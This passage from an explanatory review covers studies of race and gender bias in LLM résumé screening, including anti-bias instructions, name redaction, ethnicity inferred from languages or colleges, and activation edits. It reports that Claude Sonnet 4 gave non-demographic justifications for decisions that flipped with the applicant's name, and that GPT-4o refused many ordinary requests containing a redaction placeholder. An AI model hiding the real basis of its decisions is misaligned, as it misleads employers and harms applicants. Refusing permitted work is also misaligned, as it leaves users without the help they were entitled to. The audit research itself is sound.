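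The table shows how many percentage points higher the interview rate was for Black candidates than for White candidates. The first two columns of figures are averages over the four instructions, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Simple prompt | With details about Meta | Range across instructions, with Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 7.1 to 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 5.4 to 11.3 |
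| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 1.3 to 9.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 4.1 to 14.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 7.2 to 12.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 3.5 |

The models also favored women, usually by a smaller margin. No instruction was best for every model. The warning about legal consequences gave the smallest gap for Mistral but one of the largest for Gemini.

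Meta's careers page praises diversity, which could have encouraged the models to favor Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity and found gaps of similar size. The gaps also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir, so Meta's wording does not fully explain them.

Mistral's preference for Black candidates became stronger when the prompt included the details about Meta, but by less than the increase in the gap from 1.9 to 11.6 percentage points suggests. In the simple prompt, Mistral accepted 86% of White candidates, which left little room for a higher rate among Black candidates. With the details about Meta, it accepted 34% of White candidates. Measured in log-odds, the preference grew from about 0.18 to 0.49. A preference of 0.49 would have produced a gap of about 5 points in the simple prompt.

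Names and pronouns conveyed race and gender even in the simple prompts, where the gaps were small. Since the surrounding details changed but the type of signal didn't, this experiment doesn't establish that instructions fail on signals, although it is sometimes interpreted that way. It also can't show how much the instructions helped, because every prompt contained one. Without them, the gaps might have been larger or about the same.

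Asking the models for one or two sentences of reasoning before their answer seemed to help at first. With the details about Meta, the average race gap was 0.1 points for Gemini and 2.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Karvonen and Marks also told the models to accept only candidates in about the top 10%, the gap rose to 7.4 points for Gemini and 7.8 for Claude. GPT-4o's gap rose only from 3.9 to 4.6 points, although its interview rate fell from about 80% to 20%.

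The written reasoning didn't reveal the preference. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. In one case, the model accepted Tamika Williams, saying that her technical skills from the military would transfer to a private company. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, and gave his lack of experience at modern technology companies as one reason. An employer who read only the second explanation would have no reason to suspect discrimination.

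Smaller models can respond to instructions in stranger ways. Nguyen and Tan added several of the instructions from the Claude 2.0 experiment, slightly reworded, to their university applications:

| Instruction to Gemma 2B | Bias score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% |
| Do not discriminate | 19.6 | 30% |
| Do not discriminate, as it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | 42% |
| It is very important that demographics not matter | 5.5 | 4% |
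| We do not support affirmative action | 0 | 0% |

The last two instructions lowered the score by making the model reject nearly everyone. Most of the instructions made Llama do the opposite and admit almost all applicants, so a low bias score was not evidence of fairness in either case. But models this small follow instructions poorly, so these failures are weak evidence of what a leading model would do.

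In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction on larger models in Japanese. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and put 12 men's and 12 women's names on each, all with the surname Sato. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Women's names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on average.

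The researchers told the models to disregard the name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. Unlike most anti-bias instructions, this one identified the signal. It reduced the preference for women by an estimated 0.023 points, with an interval from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021. It may have had no effect, and at best it removed about two fifths of the preference. In Llama 3.3 70B, the preference was larger with the instruction than without it. This is better evidence than the American experiment that an instruction can fail on names, because the researchers ran the same task with and without the instruction. But they tested only one wording and never stated the candidate's gender, so the same instruction might also have failed when gender was stated.

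### What remains after redaction

Hoffstedde and colleagues also replaced the names with a placeholder, using software that OpenAI released for hiding personal information. It found every name, and nearly all of the preference for women disappeared. This result was guaranteed, because the men's and women's versions of each résumé differed only in the name and were identical without it. The test confirms that the name caused the difference, but real résumés can reveal gender without a name, as the Texas teaching applications did.

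The placeholder also caused GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests that contained it, perhaps because the marker for a private person triggered its safety training. Hoffstedde and colleagues therefore left GPT-4o out of this part of the analysis. An employer would need to check for such refusals before relying on redaction, and could try a more ordinary placeholder such as "the candidate".

Redaction also doesn't remove random variation. The models gave different scores to the same redacted text in 17% of comparisons, even at a temperature of zero.

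*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a résumé sorter already in use, shows how redaction software can miss names. The researchers tested the sorter on 300 résumés in which they knew the position of every identifier. Its redaction step removed all email addresses and 87.9% of phone numbers, but at first it entirely missed names with a middle initial, such as "Ada K. Lovelace". After the researchers fixed this, it removed 96.6% of surnames.

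In this system, names that the redaction step missed would have done little harm. Swapping the name changed a résumé's score by about 0.6 points out of 100, roughly as much as changing the phone number. Hiding affiliations, which the redaction step deliberately keeps, changed it by about twice as much. The institutions on these résumés were invented, so real institutions with well-known reputations could affect scores more.

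Affiliations can also signal race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their résumés and added a line saying the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. Half of the versions named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and the other half named Georgetown University or Emory University, whose students are mostly not Black. They matched the colleges by city, with Howard and Georgetown in Washington and Morehouse and Emory in Atlanta.

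When the prompt included the details about Meta, all four open models selected more candidates from Howard and Morehouse for interviews. Averaged across the instructions, the gaps ranged from 2.3 points for Gemma-2 27B to 7.6 for Mistral and Gemma-3 12B. The largest gap with a single instruction was 13.1 points. Redacting names would not have prevented these gaps.

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the colleges differ in more than race. Morehouse, for instance, is a men's college, so it also signals gender. With only two colleges per group, the formula for the choice of names gives a standard error from the choice of colleges alone of s × √(2/2) = s, the typical difference between one college and its group's average. The best evidence that the models were responding to race is that an activation edit aimed at race reduced the gap.

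A résumé can reveal ethnicity even without a name. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each, varying the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. The models they tested inferred both ethnicity and gender with accuracy scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Across 18 models, the versions suggesting Chinese and Caucasian men tended to do best.

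Tan and colleagues say that ethnicity is inferred mainly from languages. They removed the details one category at a time, leaving languages for last, and Gemini 3 Flash still recognized ethnicity almost perfectly until the languages were gone. This shows that languages alone are enough to reveal ethnicity, but the other details might be enough too.

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) used 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, all of which listed English as the only language. The versions differed in a short passage about community work and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were obvious, but with faint clues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. Deleting the language field would therefore not hide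 an applicant's background.

However, the models hardly acted on what they could infer. Any shared difference in suitability scores between the minority and Anglo versions was smaller than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Most models also recommended every candidate for the shortlist, so the yes-or-no decisions provided little information.

The studies from Singapore and Sydney used different models and clues, but their measures may also explain some of the disagreement. Tan and colleagues measured, among other things, how often a group's résumés received the highest score given for a job. If one version of a résumé scores 91 and the rest score 90, only one group gets the top score, although an employer would probably treat them all alike. Chen and Xiao calculated the same measure and found that the ranking of groups varied from model to model, with wide margins of error. A model's ability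 to infer a person's background from a redacted résumé is a reason to test its decisions, but it is not evidence that they are biased.

### Editing the representation of race and gender

Karvonen and Marks used a simpler edit than the subspace method. They assumed that race corresponds to a single direction in a model's activations, and gender to another. They found these directions by running the models on the short synthetic texts from the Claude 2.0 experiment, then tested the edit on real résumés.

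The first step for race is to average the activations over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, separately for each layer of the model. Call these two averages r₁ and r₂. Their difference, scaled by how much each number normally varies, gives the direction:

d = (r₁ − r₂) / (σ + ε)

Here σ is the standard deviation of each number in the activations, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Without this scaling, a few numbers that always vary a lot could dominate the result. Dividing d by its length gives u, a direction of length 1.

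The next step finds the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

b = ½ (r₁·u + r₂·u)

The product r₁·u measures how far the first group's average lies along u. When the model later reads a résumé, each activation v moves along u until it reaches the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and the group averages lie at 3 and 1 along it, so b is 2, midway between them. An activation of (5, 2.5) lies at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5 along u, which is 3 more than b. The edit subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (3.2, 0.1), which lies at 2. It moves every other activation to 2 along u as well, whatever the applicant's race, and doesn't change the part at right angles to u. Karvonen and Marks made this shift for race and gender together, at every layer and for every token.

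They moved activations to the midpoint because setting the value along u to zero had made the Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers. Zero may be far from any value that a model's activations normally have along that direction.

In the next table, a positive gap again means the model favored Black candidates or the historically Black colleges. Each gap is averaged over the four instructions, with the details about Meta in the prompt. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All figures are in percentage points.

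| Model | Names, before | Names, after | College, before | College, after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 | −0.1 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the bias remaining after the edit was typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. This is true of averages across instructions, but the bias was sometimes larger with a single instruction. Gemma-3 12B favored applicants from Georgetown and Emory by 4.5 points in one case and women by 5.4 points in another. Chance could account for much of these gaps, because each interview rate comes from only about 220 decisions. The edit also worked when the prompt combined details about General Motors with strict selection, where no race gap exceeded 1.8 points with any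 instruction.

The reduction for colleges is the most informative result for comparing signals, because the edit came from texts that didn't use colleges to convey race. It suggests that the models represent what they infer from "Morehouse" and from a name in partly the same way. An edit along a random direction would be a useful control, since a large enough disturbance might shrink any gap.

Such a control matters because the edit closed the gap in Gemma-3 12B but also raised its interview rates for both groups, from about 48% to 67% for White candidates and from about 59% to 67% for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks describe such shifts as primarily the correction of bias, but removing an advantage for Black candidates would not by itself raise their interview rate by 8 points. The result for Mistral looks more like a correction, since its rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to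 33% while its rate for White candidates hardly changed, from 34% to 33%.

Nguyen and Tan had much less success when they applied an edit to a new kind of prompt. When they learned an edit from university applications written as ordinary sentences and used it on the same information in a bulleted list, Gemma's bias score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but its acceptance rate also fell, from 41% to 4%. On job applications, the edit learned from university applications lowered the score from 7.3 to 2.7 and barely changed the acceptance rate. Removing a random subspace also lowered the score, to 4.0, so much of that improvement may have had nothing to do with race.

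For Llama, the edit failed even on the job applications used to derive it. The bias score rose from 26.8 to 37.8, and the order of the groups reversed. The acceptance rate for applicants with White names rose from 50% to 85%, while the rate for those with Asian names fell from 83% to 20%.

The two methods differ in several ways that could explain why one transferred better. Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters and edited one direction per attribute throughout the model. Nguyen and Tan used models with 2 and 3 billion parameters and edited hundreds of dimensions at one layer, just before the answer. Their search selected whatever part of the model's internal state changed the decision when the name changed, which could include class or familiarity as well as race. Running both edits on the same models and prompts would show which difference matters.

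Both edits require access to the model's internal state. An employer can make them to a downloaded model such as Gemma, but not to one that a company offers only through its own servers, unless that company builds the edit in. Otherwise, the employer can only change the prompt or the application.
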